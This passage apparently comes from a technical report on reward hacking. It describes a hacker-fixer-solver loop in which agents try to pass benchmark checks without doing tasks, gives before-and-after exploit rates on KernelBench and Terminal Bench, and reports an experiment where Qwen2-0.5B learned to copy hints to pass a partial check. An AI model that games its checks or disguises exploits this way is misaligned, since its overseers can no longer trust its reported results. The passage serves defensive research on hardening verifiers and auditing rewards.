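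*CoRe* shows how a check can lose its independence from the reward. Each week, the team trained a new candidate and deployed it only if three reward-related measures improved and four other measures stayed within set limits. Over five months, 16 of 20 candidates passed. Three of the four rejections came from the four other measures, so these did affect which models users received. Two of these measures, average length and the share of rewrites cut off, had revealed the original problem, but they became less useful for detecting new problems once the repaired reward penalized both directly.

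### Attacking and repairing a check before training

A developer can look for weaknesses in a penalty before training a policy against it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares the verdicts of imperfect checks with the correct verdicts on generated test cases before any training. In its experiments, policies exploited checks that tended to accept outputs they should have rejected. A developer could similarly test a text penalty on known disguised copies and honest texts.

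Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automate the search for weaknesses and the repairs. Their method alternates three language-model agents:

1. The hacker tries to pass a task's automatic check without doing the task. It can read the check's code for most of the process.
2. The fixer changes the check to block the successful attack.
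3. The solver does the task honestly. If the new check rejects its solution, the program discards the change and the fixer tries again.

The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. Tasks that use similar checks can share repairs.

The team hardened the checks for KernelBench's single-operation tasks and for 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer. Stronger models then attacked the repaired checks, with and without descriptions of published exploits. Because the KernelBench tasks share a check, the team measured the results on one of them.

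| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: published exploits that worked | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks that worked | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks that worked | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench: published exploits that worked | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks that worked | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest attempts accepted | 76% | 65% |

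The repairs held against new attackers on KernelBench but only partly on Terminal Bench, where the check also accepted fewer honest attempts. In one task, the fixer added a test that blocked fake results but also rejected some legitimate changes to the method.

The KernelBench results also depended on a later correction. To save time, the team had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, which didn't use PyTorch's standard function for loading custom kernels. The fixer blocked that function, and the final check rejected every honest kernel in the test. After the team had the fixer relax the excessive restrictions, the check accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest kernels and 92 percent of Claude's. But when the same relaxation was applied to an earlier version of the check, 61 percent of Gemini's attacks got through. A developer who loosens a check should therefore rerun all the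 old attacks.

This was still a static test, because the new attackers couldn't see the repaired check or learn from its outputs. A developer could adapt the method to a copy penalty by having one model disguise copied passages, another revise the check, and a third write legitimate text that must still pass. The result would depend on how varied the disguises and the legitimate texts were.

### Correcting the reward during training

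Few experiments compare a fixed check with one that is corrected as the policy trains. The penalty lists that grow during training are one example, but their corrections come from a language model. Moya and colleagues tested correction with reliable labels. Their model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were right, so copying the hint always passed.

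Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent copied hints and 40 percent answers that the check would reject. They then trained it for 20 rounds with GRPO. When they used the fixed check alone, 99.4 percent of the final model's answers passed it, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

In other runs, the researchers audited a random share of the accepted answers for correctness. They changed each update to make the wrong answers they found less likely, while trying to preserve the overall rise in acceptance. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2 percent of answers were correct, and when they audited a quarter, 95.2 percent were. The task had one simple exploit, and the audit labels were always right. A copy penalty would probably need more auditing, because a policy can disguise copying in many ways and readers make mistakes.

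In a simpler simulation with a fixed check, the outcome depended on how common the exploit was at the start. When exploits made up 10 percent of accepted answers, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. A developer therefore has a reason to start auditing before an evasion becomes common. Once audit results affect the training updates, they are part of the training signal, so the developer needs a separate set of labels to measure the remaining evasions.
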